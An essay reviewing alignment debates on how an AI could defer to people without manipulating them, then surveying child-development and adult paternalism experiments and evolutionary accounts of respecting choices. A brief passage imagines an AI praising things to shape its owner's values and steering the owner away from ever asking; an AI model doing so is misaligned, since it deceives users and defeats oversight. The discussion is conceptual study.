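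Byrnes thinks people ordinarily make the distinction by asking whose free will an action came from. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people attribute the act to Bob. But this treats free will as uncaused, although upbringing, hunger and other people's arguments influence everyone's choices. Byrnes looked for a better definition and found none he could use.

Max Harms suggested in 2024 that an AI should avoid making people's values different from what they would have been if it had done nothing. Harms knew that this would rule out good counsel along with manipulation. Byrnes objected that even a plain fact can change what someone wants. Harms replied in the comments that he meant only what people value for its own sake. The AI could tell a man that the shop is closed, which would change his plans, but it could not tell him harrowing stories that changed how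 much he cared about pigs. Byrnes then accepted that he might have overstated his objection, but said that Harms's distinction was too complicated and abstract for the kind of AI Byrnes hopes to build, which would have motives modelled on human sympathy and the wish for approval. The distinction would also rule out the stories about pigs even though a vegetarian might consider them excellent counsel.

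The AI could instead go by people's extrapolated preferences. Moving people towards what they would conclude after unlimited reflection would then count as counsel, and moving them away from it as manipulation. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but doubts that unlimited reflection has a definite result, since a person with infinite time to think might go mad. He also does not know how to train an AI to want this.

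Byrnes took Cannell to be suggesting that an AI would learn to protect itself from manipulation and then apply the same idea to people. He doubted this would work, because an AI that wants paperclips will resist any change to its goal on the grounds that it would lead to fewer paperclips, whereas people are still working out what they want and care how they come to decide. Cannell answered that he had not meant this, and agreed that people's openness to influence is a problem for every approach. He added that manipulating people might sometimes be the best way to empower them, a dilemma that parents also face.

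Abram Demski has explored defining an agent as anything whose results are easier to predict than its actions. For example, a novice can predict that a chess grandmaster will win but not which moves the grandmaster will play. Byrnes pointed out that a person would still count as an agent if an AI brainwashed them into wanting paperclips and they then made some by a cunning plan. A commenter who favours Demski's approach suggested looking at which changes of mind people would trust in advance. Many people refuse heroin although they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't trust that change. But the commenter expected an account of which changes deserve trust to be about as complex as human values.

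An AI could also inform people without caring what they end up wanting. Byrnes thinks such an AI could not explain anything difficult, since a teacher who doesn't care whether pupils understand will not look for a better explanation. A reader suggested that the AI could try to help people understand the arguments without trying to make them accept any particular conclusion. Examiners do something similar when they mark essays on the quality of the reasoning, whichever side the student takes. The suggestion seems a good answer to Byrnes's point, though the AI would still influence people by choosing which arguments to explain.

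Byrnes dismisses some other ideas more quickly. A rule against large effects does not separate advice from manipulation, because good advice can change a life as much as brainwashing can. Game theory usually takes people's goals as given, so it helps little in judging how someone changes them.

Finally, an AI could learn which ways of influencing people they approve of, and use only those. Byrnes thinks this gives up on a definition, and worries that an AI with strong aims of its own would gradually shift people's standards. Some commenters were more hopeful. One noted that people who hire a therapist or a coach consent to influence, but another replied that some clients later feel manipulated. One thought it would be enough to tell an AI never to manipulate its owner and to report any doubtful cases. If the AI admitted, when asked, that it praised pink ponies because it wanted a future full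 of them, the owner could tell it to stop. A sceptic replied that a clever AI could steer the owner away from ever asking, using only methods the owner would not recognise as manipulation at the time.

A helper can defer to people without knowing what they want by empowering them, and the formula for empowerment takes one line. But the formula also allows the helper to change what people want, which most people would not call respect. It therefore needs a clause against manipulation, and Byrnes suspects that manipulation has no exact definition that would be useful here.

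A benefactor who goes by their own standard may not need this clause. A doctor who cares only about a patient's blood pressure can frighten the patient into taking the pills without violating that standard. A rough ban on lies, threats and drugging would rule out much of the worst manipulation by a deferential benefactor, at least among people of roughly equal power. But the ban would not help the lonely man if every dose were honestly labelled.

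## When do children start giving others what those others want?

Small children would not manage deferential kindness if it were very hard to carry out. Psychologists have mostly tested whether they can manage it by having an adult who likes one food ask for something to eat. A child who likes a different food then has to choose what to give her.

### Crackers and broccoli

Most later work starts from an experiment in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, by Repacholi and Gopnik (1997). They tested 81 infants aged about 14 months and 78 aged about 18 months. Each infant had 45 seconds to try a bowl of Goldfish crackers and a bowl of raw broccoli. As the researchers expected, most infants (93%) preferred the crackers.

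The experimenter then tasted both foods herself. With about half the infants she shared their taste, smiling at the crackers and grimacing at the broccoli. With the others she did the reverse, saying things like "Eww! Crackers!" She then asked, "Can you give me some?" and held out her hand exactly halfway between the bowls, so the infants had to work out which food she meant from her earlier reactions. The table shows how many gave her the food she liked, leaving out infants who gave her nothing.

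| Age | Adult liked crackers | Adult liked broccoli |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 13 of 18 (72%) | 1 of 8 (13%) |
| 18 months | 22 of 29 (76%) | 18 of 26 (69%) |

The younger infants mostly gave the adult crackers regardless of which food she liked, while the older ones usually gave her the food she liked. Even a few weeks seemed to matter within the older group. When the adult liked broccoli, 11 of the 12 infants older than about 18.3 months gave it to her, but only 7 of the 14 younger infants in that group did.

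The figures look weaker when refusals are included. About 68% of the 14-month-olds and 30% of the 18-month-olds gave the adult nothing, so the result for 14-month-olds whose adult liked broccoli is based on eight children. Of the 39 or so 18-month-olds who met such an adult, slightly fewer than half gave her broccoli.

Repacholi and Gopnik think that most of the older infants who refused understood the request but did not want to share. Six of the 18-month-olds offered the adult a cracker and then snatched it back, and all six did so with an adult who liked crackers. They seem to have known what she wanted but been unwilling to give it up.

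Repacholi and Gopnik doubt that the infants gave broccoli just to see the adult smile again, because the younger infants could have done the same, and because the infants found her disgusted face more interesting and often laughed at it. People who pretend to like a food do not usually eat it, which makes it less likely that the infants thought she was pretending to like broccoli. Repacholi and Gopnik could not tell whether the infants understood wants in general or only tastes in food.

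### Later tests

Other researchers have confirmed that younger infants tend to fail. Doan, Denison and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to reason about desires*, tested infants aged 14 to 17 months with an adult who always disliked their favourite food. In one group 15 of 55 gave her the food she liked, as did 9 of 29 in another. If we again count only the infants who gave her something, about a third were right. Infants of this age are therefore probably less self-centred than we would infer from the original one in eight.

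Hobbs and Spelke (2015) describe the success of 18-month-olds as fragile, citing later studies by Wright and Poulin-Dubois and by Chiarella and colleagues. Parents' reports also point to a later age. *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)* (Hoicka, Soy-Telli and colleagues, 2021) asked roughly 1,000 parents whether their child understood, for example, that other people might like broccoli even if the child did not. According to the parents, a quarter of children understand this at 22 to 23 months, half at 28 to 29 months and three quarters at 32 to 33 months.

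Parents may be slow to notice this, since toddlers rarely have to feed someone with unusual tastes. The question parents answered was also broader than what the experiment tested. In the experiment, the adult had made her tastes very obvious just beforehand. A child could pass the test with that help and still forget in everyday life that her father hates jam.

Some psychologists think that toddlers can pass this test without any idea of what another person wants. Lorimer (2020) set out to test one such "minimalist" account in *An empirical test of the minimalism theory of theory of mind development*. On this account, children learn to predict people by noticing patterns in what people do and, later, in what people say about their minds. An 18-month-old might give the adult broccoli only because the child has noticed that people eat more of the foods they smile at.

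Others argue that children under about four understand only that things are desirable in themselves, and not that a thing can be desirable from one person's point of view. Such a child might think that broccoli suits an adult in the way water suits a plant, without understanding that the adult sees it as desirable. *Children Understand Subjective (Undesirable) Desires Before they Understand Subjective (False) Beliefs* tests this with wicked desires, whose aims are attractive only to the person who has them. Children understood such desires before they understood that people can have false beliefs. This suggests that children learn fairly early that what is desirable can depend on the person, but not that they know this at 18 months.

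If one of these simpler explanations is right, giving people what they want takes even less understanding than it seems to. But a toddler who is only following a pattern is not giving the adult broccoli because the adult wants it, so the gift would not yet be deferential kindness.

### Learning that tastes differ

*The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) explains the change between 14 and 18 months as a sensible response to evidence. In its model, a child compares the hypothesis that everyone has the same tastes with the hypothesis that each person has their own. The first is simpler because it requires only one set of likes and dislikes for everyone.

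The hypothesis that people have separate tastes can fit almost any pattern of choices, so it cannot give a high probability to any one pattern. If the people around a child mostly agree, the hypothesis that they share the same tastes predicts their choices better. But under that hypothesis every disagreement is a fluke, so it becomes less believable as disagreements build up. Statisticians use the term "Bayesian Occam's razor" for this automatic preference for simpler hypotheses, which lasts until the evidence outweighs it.

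Lucas and colleagues also assume that a child sees ten times as many of her own choices as of anyone else's. A child who thinks everyone has the same tastes therefore infers those tastes mostly from her own choices, and in practice assumes that others like what she likes.

The child also needs an assumption about how tastes lead to choices. In the model, if option i is worth u_i to a person, she chooses it with probability

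P(i) = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

where the sum covers all the options available. Someone who values crackers at 2.2 and broccoli at 0 takes crackers about 90% of the time, so one odd choice proves little but a consistent run of them reveals a taste. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this rule a planner. It is the kind of assumption that they say an observer needs before inferring anyone's wants.

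An example with invented numbers shows how the change could happen. Suppose a child starts out 90% confident that tastes are shared. If tastes are shared, everyone takes crackers 90% of the time. If tastes are separate, 80% of people love crackers and take them 90% of the time, while the other 20% love broccoli and take it 90% of the time.

She first sees three relatives take crackers. Each choice has a probability of 0.9 if tastes are shared and 0.74 if they are separate (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), so her confidence in shared tastes rises slightly. Then her brother takes broccoli three times. The probability of this is 0.001 if tastes are shared (0.1³) and about 0.147 if they are separate (0.8 × 0.1³ + 0.2 × 0.9³), almost 150 times as high.

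| What the child has seen so far | Confidence in shared tastes | Chance, in her view, that a woman who smiled at broccoli wants broccoli |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 22% |
| Three relatives take crackers | 94% | 18% |
| Her brother takes broccoli once | 86% | 26% |
| Her brother takes broccoli again | 49% | 51% |
| Her brother takes broccoli a third time | 10% | 63% |

In the last column, the woman's smile counts as one choice of broccoli. The child sees the same smile in every row, but by the end takes it as a sign of what the woman wants.

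Lucas and colleagues ran simulations with a wider range of foods and found a similar change. Their results matched the infants' behaviour better when the learner started 90% confident in shared tastes than when it started 50% confident. This match only weakly supports the model, because they already knew the infants' results when they chose the starting confidence and the imaginary family's diet.

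Ma and Xu's experiment with 16-month-olds, which Lucas and colleagues also discuss, is a better test. An adult picked out a boring toy six times. Later, 44% of the infants offered her a boring toy if most of the toys she chose from had been exciting, compared with 9% if all of them had been boring. The infants saw her take the boring toy equally often in both cases, so they seem to have considered what else she could have taken.

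The model also predicts that infants who see more disagreement will change sooner. Doan and colleagues tested this with 40 infants, aged between 15 and 16 months on average, who had just failed the broccoli test. Half of them watched two adults disagree about toys. For example, one adult was delighted by toy dogs and disgusted by toy trucks, and the other felt the reverse. One of the adults also disagreed with the infant about food. The other half watched the same scenes, but with adults who agreed with each other and with the infant.

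Immediately afterwards, 7 of the 20 infants in each group gave an adult the food she liked. The next day, 15 of the 20 who had seen disagreements did so, compared with 7 of the 20 who had not. The trained infants might have learned only to give away the food they did not prefer themselves. Doan and colleagues therefore gave 20 other infants the same training and tested them the next day with an adult who shared their taste. Thirteen gave her the food they both liked, which suggests that most had not learned this rule, though 13 out of 20 could easily be chance.

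The researchers had not expected the improvement to take a day. They suggest that sleep may have helped, or that the first test gave the infants extra training. They also acknowledge that the samples were small. Luck also plays a large part in a single test at this age. Every infant in the comparison group failed at first, but seven passed soon afterwards without having seen anyone disagree.

In this model, the child's theory of other people becomes more complicated, but her motive can stay the same. A child who wants to please the adult will give crackers as long as she thinks everyone likes crackers, and broccoli once she understands that this adult prefers it.

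### Requests that would not help

Older children sometimes understand what a person has asked for but give her something else. In *When Kids Know Better*, Martin and Olson (2013) studied how three-year-olds respond to requests that would defeat the adult's own purpose. Nicholson's *Three-Year-Olds Know Better* reports that 58 children first examined working and useless versions of several objects, such as a working marker and a dried-up one. An adult then asked for the useless version. In one case, she wanted to pour water and asked for a cup that the child knew was cracked. The children usually gave her an intact cup instead.

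The BPS Research Digest (2013) reports that the children happily handed the adult a broken object when it was good enough for what she wanted to do, so they had no general objection to handing over broken things.

Martin and Olson call this paternalistic helping, but the children were serving the adult's own aim. She wanted to pour water, and would have asked for the other cup if she had known about the crack. The children acted on that extrapolated preference instead of her stated one, in about the easiest case possible.

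Children also expect other people to override a request that would not serve the requester's goal. Yang and Liberman (2025), in *Children's expectations of paternalistic helping*, told 502 children aged 3 to 12 about a character, Alex, who asks to borrow a cup without knowing that it has a hole in it. When Alex wanted a drink of water, 48 of 71 children expected the owner to hand over a different, unbroken cup. When Alex wanted to stop a ball from rolling away, which either cup could do, only 31 of 74 expected this. Older children were more likely than younger ones to expect the owner to override the request.

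In a second study, Yang and Liberman also told the children how Alex and the owner got on. When the two were classmates, 77 of 129 children expected Alex to get the unbroken cup. When they were enemies, 75 of 120 expected Alex to get the broken cup Alex had requested. Many children apparently realise that someone can do exactly what was asked out of indifference or spite.

### Chocolate that makes someone sick

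Replacing a cracked cup doesn't require any view about what is good for people. In *What You Want Versus What's Good for You*, Martin, Lin and Olson (2016) tested whether five-year-olds would override another person's wish for the sake of that person's health. Each child watched a video of another child, called Benjamin or Simone, and believed the conversation was live. Benjamin said he wanted chocolate rather than fruit snacks. His mother then came in and reminded him that chocolate always made him really sick, and he agreed. The five-year-old could send him one of the two snacks by dropping it down a red chute.

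Only 5 of 20 children sent the chocolate. In a comparison group, the mother mentioned that Benjamin had been sick but did not blame the chocolate, and 15 of 20 sent it. Nearly all the children could say afterwards which snack he had asked for, so those who sent fruit snacks had not forgotten his wish.

When the alternative to chocolate was carrots, however, the children did not override Benjamin's request, even though the chocolate would make him sick. They sent carrots to a child who asked for them, so they were not just sending what they would have liked themselves. A sweet fruit snack, unlike a carrot, gives Benjamin most of what he was hoping for. The children seem to have weighed Benjamin's health against how far the substitute was from what he wanted. They resemble the in-between benefactors that Dziewulski and Woźny describe, who give some weight to their own ranking and some to the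 other person's.

When the alternative was carrots, the children sent the chocolate even though the mother had made the same remark, which suggests that they didn't take it as a ban on chocolate.

It is harder to rule out that the children who overrode Benjamin were still deferring to him. He asked for chocolate before his mother reminded him of its effects, and he presumably did not want to be sick, so a child who sent fruit snacks may have been giving him what he would want after thinking about it. The children's explanations do not settle this, since only 4 of the 15 who overrode him mentioned that he might get sick. In a clearer test, Benjamin would say after the reminder that chocolate is worth being sick for, so a child who still withheld it would be using her own standard.

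### What the order of development can show

Going by age alone, these studies would suggest that benefiting others by one's own standard is the more complex disposition. At about 18 months, children give an adult the broccoli she likes, but the clearest evidence of children overriding someone's wish for that person's own good comes from five-year-olds.

But the ages are a poor guide, because the researchers gave different tasks to children of different ages. Martin and colleagues chose five-year-olds because younger children struggle to keep in mind what someone wants, what will happen if they get it and what else is available. A two-year-old may care just as much about Benjamin's stomach but be unable to connect it with the chocolate.

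A skill can appear later because it requires more knowledge, even if the motive is no more complex. A girl can hand her grandmother a drawing years before she can mail her one, though she wants to please her both times. Children as young as 14 months will help an adult whose goal is obvious, for instance by picking up something she has dropped and is reaching for. The same infants would probably give her crackers when she wanted broccoli, perhaps because they don't yet know that tastes differ. The training study supports this explanation, since it taught infants about disagreement but not about kindness. But knowledge may not be all that develops, since Hobbs and Spelke found that 14-month-olds could understand a person's goal before they could help with it appropriately.

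Children also seem to acquire the knowledge behind the two kinds of behaviour at about the same age. To replace a cracked cup, a child has to realise that the adult doesn't know about the crack. According to the parents' answers to Hoicka and colleagues, half of children understand at 26 to 27 months that other people may not know what the child knows. Only about two months later, half understand that other people may want different things.

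Respecting preferences and benefiting people by one's own standard can only lead a child to act differently once the child knows that people want different things. So although 14-month-olds seem to give people what the infants themselves think is best, this doesn't show that own-standard benevolence comes first. An infant who believes that everyone likes crackers is trying to give the adult what she wants and getting it wrong, like Shaw's man with the chocolate ice cream. An infant who thinks that crackers are the better food may see no difference between what the adult wants and what is good for her.

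Even if children defer to other people's wants very early, deference might still take a long description to specify. Newborns look at faces more than at other things, but a program that recognises faces would not be short. Evolution may have supplied much of what toddlers need to work out what other people want, as Armstrong suggests it did for adults. A mind that didn't inherit this would have to acquire it another way.

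Children's own desires can also keep them from giving other people what those people want. Atance, Belanger and Meltzoff (2010), in *Preschoolers' understanding of others' desires*, asked children to choose a present for their mother when she wanted something different from what they did. Three- and four-year-olds did worse than five-year-olds, but children of all three ages chose a suitable present more often if the researchers had first given them what they wanted themselves. Getting their own wish cannot have taught them about their mother's tastes, so many must have known what she would like but been distracted by their own desires.

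## Do adults help others on the others' terms?

Nearly all adults know that tastes differ, yet they often give people things those people don't want. Suppose a friend of the doll collector buys her something other than a doll. He may not know that she wants one, he may know but think dolls are a waste of money, or he may care about something else, such as surprising her. Only in the second case does he have a judgment to hold back, so only that case could show that restraint is hard. In the first, telling him about the dolls would be enough to change his present. In the third, his motive is one that can get in the way of any kind of generosity.

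The difference matters because Christiano's main evidence that a powerful mind might respect weaker beings' wishes is that humans do.

### Limiting a stranger's choices

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, studied people who could limit a stranger's choices at no cost to themselves. In Cologne in 2018, they showed 303 participants several menus, each with three ways of receiving money. For each menu, the participants decided which options a later participant, the recipient, could choose from. The table shows one menu and how often participants withheld each option.

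| Option | Paid today | Paid in six months | Total | Withheld by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most patient | €0 | €15 | €15 | 4.3% |
| Middle | €2 | €12 | €14 | 8.3% |
| Least patient | €4 | €2 | €6 | 38.9% |

The design ruled out several other motives. Participants could make their opinion known by advising against an option without removing it. Recipients ranked all three options without knowing which were available, so a shorter menu spared them neither effort nor temptation. In 65% of the cases where participants removed an option, they said the shorter menu was better for the recipient. In about 25%, they said it was worse, which suggests carelessness or some motive other than kindness.

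Participants might have removed options because they didn't know what the recipient wanted, so in some rounds they read his description of himself as patient or impatient, and as either happy with this or often regretful. On average, they let a happily impatient recipient take about 31 cents more straight away than one who regretted his impatience, so they gave some weight to his own view. But the most they let the happily impatient recipient take straight away works out at about €3.45 on average, from a menu of €0, €4 or €5. For the average to be that low, at least three in ten participants must have removed the €5 option, even though they knew he wanted the money sooner and was content with that.

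Participants may have been trying to protect recipients from temptation, which would be a way of deferring to extrapolated preferences. To test this, the researchers postponed every payment on some menus by a week, so that no option offered immediate cash. Participants expected recipients to choose more patiently from these menus but withheld options at least as often, which suggests that they disapproved of impatience itself.

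Among participants who ever removed an option, the most patient were the strictest, letting recipients take about €1 less straight away than the least patient did. This counts against the explanation that people who find it hard to wait for money restrict others because they assume everyone has the same weakness, since the least patient would then have been the strictest. Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that people try to bring others' choices into line with their own ideals. The study gives weaker evidence on whether the restrictions reflect ideals or tastes, because a person who simply likes saving might impose the same limits as one who considers it a virtue. Opinions about real policies showed the same pattern, with lighter drinkers more in favour of raising alcohol taxes somewhere else.

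Participants also misjudged how many recipients their limits would affect. People tended to assume that others would choose as they did, so patient participants set stricter limits without expecting to overrule more recipients. Among participants who set limits, 29.5% of the most patient quarter underestimated how many people their limits would affect, compared with 9% of the least patient quarter. On average, though, participants who set limits overestimated the effect. They expected to overrule 9.5% of recipients, but the true figure was 5.6%, because few people chose the impatient options when free to.

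In another version of the experiment, participants had no reason to dispute the recipient's preferences. Each option combined euros with an invented currency, both paid on the same day, and only the recipient knew the exchange rate. Participants removed an option and called this helpful in 11.7% of rounds, compared with 26% in the ordinary version. This suggests that more than half of the well-meant restrictions in the ordinary version came from disapproval of what recipients might want.

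However, 38.3% of participants never removed anything in the main rounds, even though they advised recipients against impatient options much as the others did. When the researchers made them pick a single option for the recipient, they also picked much the same ones as the others. One explained, "I will not dictate anyone's choice, even though I have a strong opinion." These participants could therefore hold back their own judgment, at least when the recipient stood to lose no more than a few euros.

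The researchers found little sign that participants restricted others because they enjoyed control. In the later food-aid experiment, which Ambuehl and Bernheim also worked on, an aversion to granting autonomy seemed to be the main motive. The difference may arise because people are more reluctant to trust those on food benefits than fellow participants in a laboratory.

### Patches or cash for a smoker

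When people give away their own money, they can choose a gift that influences what the recipient does. In *Is Altruism Paternalistic?*, Jacobsson, Johannesson and Borgquist (2007) invited people to donate to a smoker with diabetes. One group could give money and another nicotine patches. The smoker was willing to pay something for patches, but less than their shop price.

Suppose a pack of patches costs €40 but is worth only €25 to the recipient. He would rather have €40 in cash, and could still buy the patches with it if he changed his mind. A deferential donor who understood this would give cash. But the group that could give patches donated 40% more on average than the group that could give money. When donors could give either, more than 90% of donations were patches. These donors resemble Andersson and Lindberg's safety paternalists, who will pay for a relative's safety device but not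 for a voucher of the same value.

Fear that the smoker would spend the money on cigarettes probably doesn't fully explain the donors' choices. Jacobsson and colleagues got similar results when they offered food stamps instead of money, and when they offered exercise instead of patches.

Letting donors help by their own standard can still leave the smoker better off by his, because they then give more. For every €100 that the money group gave, the patches group gave €140 worth of patches. If he values patches at more than about 71% of their price (100/140), he gains more from the patches group. At €25 for a €40 pack, he values them at 62.5% of their price, so €140 worth of patches is worth only €87.50 to him, less than the €100 in money.

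It is less clear that the donors overrode the smoker's wishes. Many smokers want to stop but can't, and someone who won't pay full price for patches today may be grateful for them a year later. A donor who gives him patches may be serving his wish to stop, much as a colleague might help the dieter by keeping cake out of sight. The Cologne experiment is better evidence of disagreement because its participants restricted people who said they were happy with their impatience.

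### Restrictions for everyone else

Behavioral Scientist's *The Paradox of Helping* suggests that a person asked for a few dollars for lunch might offer cash to a friend but part of a sandwich to a homeless person, because they doubt that the homeless person would spend the money wisely.

People also distinguish between others and themselves in this way. In *Endorsing Help For Others That You Oppose For Yourself*, Schroeder, Waytz and Epley (2017) asked 98 Americans which of two policies would be more effective against each of five problems. Against unhealthy eating, for instance, a government could ban fast-food dishes high in cholesterol or require restaurants to display calorie counts. On average, participants thought the restrictive policy would be more effective for the average citizen on 2.58 of the five problems, but for themselves on only 1.58. About 55% thought a compulsory limit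 on credit-card spending would be more effective than clearer information for the average citizen, while 35% thought so for themselves.

This is the reverse of the mistake Shaw warned about, because a participant who followed the golden rule literally would have left other people freer.

Schroeder and colleagues suspect that people restrict others because they think others have less self-control and foresight than they do. The 98 participants rated the average citizen as less capable than themselves, but these ratings did not clearly account for their choice of policies. In an earlier version with 162 people, the ratings accounted for the whole difference.

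The researchers also tried changing what people believed about others. They told 202 people about an unnamed African country, presenting the same facts in a flattering or an unflattering way. For example, some read that 86% of its people were literate and others that 14% were illiterate. Each reader then chose how much of a 25-cent bonus to keep and how much to give to GiveDirectly, which gives poor people cash, and to the Red Cross, which represented charities that give goods. Those who read the flattering version gave GiveDirectly about 2 cents more than the Red Cross, while those who read the unflattering version gave it about 1 cent less.

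In a similar experiment at a Chicago museum, 518 visitors voted on which charity should receive $1,000 from an anonymous donor. Oxfam would buy goods that it thought best for poor people in Kenya and Uganda, and GiveDirectly would give them the money to spend as they liked. Overall, 58.1% voted for Oxfam. GiveDirectly received 46.3% of the votes from visitors who heard the recipients described as ambitious entrepreneurs, and 37.5% from those who heard them described as hungry and often illiterate. One visitor's reason was that "most poor people don't know what to do with the money."

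The museum result has other possible explanations. More visitors knew of Oxfam, and an entrepreneur may have more use for cash than a hungry person does. The second explanation doesn't apply to the experiment with the unnamed country, because both groups read the same facts.

People sometimes doubt themselves too. Americans surveyed the day after Thanksgiving, when many had overeaten, rated restrictive anti-obesity policies as more effective for themselves than Americans surveyed the day before did. So people may apply the same rule to themselves and others, that those with poor self-control need restrictions, but usually overestimate how many others have poor self-control.

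This kind of disagreement is about competence rather than values. A voter may want Kenyan families to achieve their own goals but doubt that they will manage it with cash. Evidence could change that voter's mind, and Schroeder and colleagues cite research suggesting that cash can help poor people achieve their ambitions more effectively than goods. The Cologne participants who disapproved of impatience would be harder to persuade, because they already knew what the recipient wanted.

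Most official aid also restricts the recipient. Schroeder and colleagues report that almost all countries provide most of their aid as goods and services. This is weak evidence of how kind people are, because a government may also want to please voters or support its own farmers. Schroeder and colleagues also cite earlier research that found people are more likely to resent restricted aid and less likely to accept it.

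### Ignoring the wish list

A giver who has the recipient's wish list knows what the recipient wants. *Give them what they want* (Gino and Flynn, 2011) reported five studies in which recipients appreciated presents more if they had asked for them. Givers expected recipients to appreciate requested and unrequested presents equally.

In one of the studies, recipients made wish lists on Amazon, and the researchers told half the givers to choose something from the list and the other half to choose a surprise (Jarrett, 2011, *The psychology of gift giving*). Recipients found the presents from their lists more thoughtful and more personal. Because the researchers assigned the choice, the study doesn't measure how often givers ignore a list of their own accord, but it does suggest that they misjudge the effect of doing so. In another study, givers predicted recipients' reactions better when the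 recipient had asked for one particular thing. In the last study, recipients said they would appreciate money even more than what they had asked for, while givers expected the opposite.

There is some reason to distrust these results. According to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025), Harvard dismissed Francesca Gino after an investigation concluded that she had manipulated data in at least four studies. Gino denies misconduct. Particle.news' *Harvard Revokes Francesca Gino's Tenure Over Data Manipulation Allegations* dates the four studies between 2012 and 2020, which would exclude the paper on gifts. But Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators recorded who handled the data in their joint work, lists her as helping to collect data for all five gift studies, which nobody seems to have repeated.

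Other research suggests why a giver might depart from a list. *Why Your Close Friends Don't Buy You What You Want* (McCombs School of Business) describes experiments in which close friends were more likely than distant ones to buy something that was not on a gift registry. They did this to show how well they knew the recipient, not to find a better present. Galak, a researcher quoted in Medical Xpress (2016), thinks that givers want to "wow" the recipient when she opens the present, whereas she cares more about how much use she will get from it. She might prefer a vacuum cleaner, even though few people are thrilled to unwrap one.

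These givers may think the recipient is right about what she wants, but they have a further aim, which could just as easily keep them from giving what they themselves think is best for her. A friend who was sure language lessons would do the collector the most good might still buy her something more exciting to unwrap. Departures from wish lists therefore don't show that deferring to other people's preferences is the harder disposition.

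### Are people pseudokind?

Christiano's argument requires only a little concern for weak agents' preferences, and the bonus experiment gives a rough measure of how much people have. The 202 readers gave GiveDirectly an average of about 4 or 5 of their 25 cents, or 16% to 20%, for strangers to spend as they liked. People are probably more generous with a tiny bonus than with their savings. But even a share ten thousand times smaller would exceed the millionth that Christiano mentioned.

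A defender of Soares could reply that people who give cash aren't always deferring to the recipients. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiments, people gave more to GiveDirectly when they thought it would be effective. Someone who gives cash because she thinks it is the quickest way to reduce poverty is following her own standard, and would switch to food parcels if she thought they worked better.

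The Cologne participants who never removed an option are harder for Soares to explain. He suggested that a benefactor may never satisfy a weak agent's preference if there is always a slightly better use for the money. These participants could have brought about what they considered a better result for free, and the recipients had no power to stop them, but they gave advice and left the choice open.

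Most of the others were not indifferent to recipients' preferences either. They were also more likely to remove an option the more money it cost the recipient, by about 2.9 percentage points for each extra euro. They seem to have tolerated recipients' preferences up to a point, giving some weight to those preferences and some to their own standard. Many of them are therefore probably pseudokind. But Soares doubted that a little weight would be enough for people to fare well by their own standards, and a recipient who wanted the €5 that a participant had removed would have fared worse by theirs.

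Christiano's claim is about humans in general, but most participants in these experiments lived in Germany or the United States. Kenyans and Ugandans took part only as recipients, so the experiments didn't test how they treat other people's preferences.

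## Why did humans come to respect one another's choices?

Nearly four in ten participants in the Cologne experiment never limited a stranger's choices, even when they disapproved of what the stranger might choose. Such deference needs explaining, because someone who takes what he likes and arranges other people's lives to suit himself would seem likely to leave more descendants than someone who keeps asking what they want. Biologists, anthropologists and economists have offered several explanations of how humans came to be considerate. Some explain why people leave one another alone, others why they give each other what they want, and others only why they wish each other well.

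### Respecting possession

In *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (1982), the biologist John Maynard Smith analysed a game in which two animals want the same thing. A "hawk" fights until it wins or gets hurt. A "dove" retreats if the other animal attacks, and shares with another dove. A "bourgeois" fights like a hawk if it got there first and gives way like a dove if it came second.

Suppose the prize is worth 2 points, losing a fight takes away 4, and each animal arrives first half the time. Two hawks each win half their fights, so each averages (2 − 4) / 2 = −1. The table shows the average score of the animal on the left.

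| | Against a hawk | Against a dove | Against a bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bourgeois | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

Two bourgeois never fight. Each gets the prize half the time, for an average of 1. A hawk that meets a bourgeois has to fight if the bourgeois came first, for an average of −1, and takes the prize unopposed if the bourgeois came second, for 2. Its overall average is 0.5. A dove gets nothing from a bourgeois that came first and shares with one that came second, so it also averages 0.5. A rare hawk or dove in a population of bourgeois therefore does worse than everyone else and leaves fewer offspring, which makes respect for possession stable.

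Respect for possession survives only if losing a fight subtracts more than winning the prize adds. If the prize is worth 2 and losing subtracts only 1, two hawks average (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5. A hawk that meets a bourgeois gets 0.5 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 1.25. Bourgeois average only 1 against each other, so hawks spread.

Some animals seem to follow the rule. In 1978 Nick Davies reported that male speckled wood butterflies, which compete for patches of sunlight, always gave way to the male already there. When Davies got two males to treat the same patch as their own, they fought for much longer. But Stutt and Willmer argued in 1998 that residents may win because the sun has warmed them up, in which case the intruder is giving way to a stronger opponent. The game also doesn't explain why the first to arrive should keep the prize, since a rule that newcomers always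 win would give the same averages.

People apply something like the bourgeois rule to much more than patches of sunlight, including their bodies, their homes and their spare time. Carlsmith imagines a law-abiding sect whose members spend their own money on paperclips and stack the boxes in their gardens. Their neighbours may think this is a waste, but a liberal society lets them do it. A bourgeois player would also leave the boxes alone, but only because the owners would fight. It doesn't care what the sect wants, so it would never give them a paperclip. At most, then, the game explains why people treat one another's objections as a veto when the objectors can defend themselves.

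### Resisting people who give orders

A strong man may have little to fear from any one neighbour. If he would lose only 1 from a fight, the game predicts that he will take what he likes. But if the rest of the band would join in against him, his loss may rise to 4 again.

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm thought that human foragers had respected one another's choices for a very long time. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), he reviewed accounts of dozens of small societies to see what people did when someone tried to dominate them. They gossiped about him, mocked him, ignored his orders or moved away. If that failed, they sometimes killed him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy because the followers together dominated anyone who tried to lead by force.

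In 1969, Richard Lee, who lived among the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, described buying an enormous ox for a Christmas feast and being told by one person after another that it was a bag of bones. They treated successful hunters the same way. One man explained that a young hunter who kills a lot of meat comes to think of himself as a chief, so the others belittle his meat to keep him humble. Lee also recorded that a community joined together to kill a man who had murdered several people. James Woodburn wrote in 1982 that nobody among the Hadza of Tanzania can safely force the others to obey, because their hunting weapons can kill a person as easily as an animal and even a strong man has to sleep.

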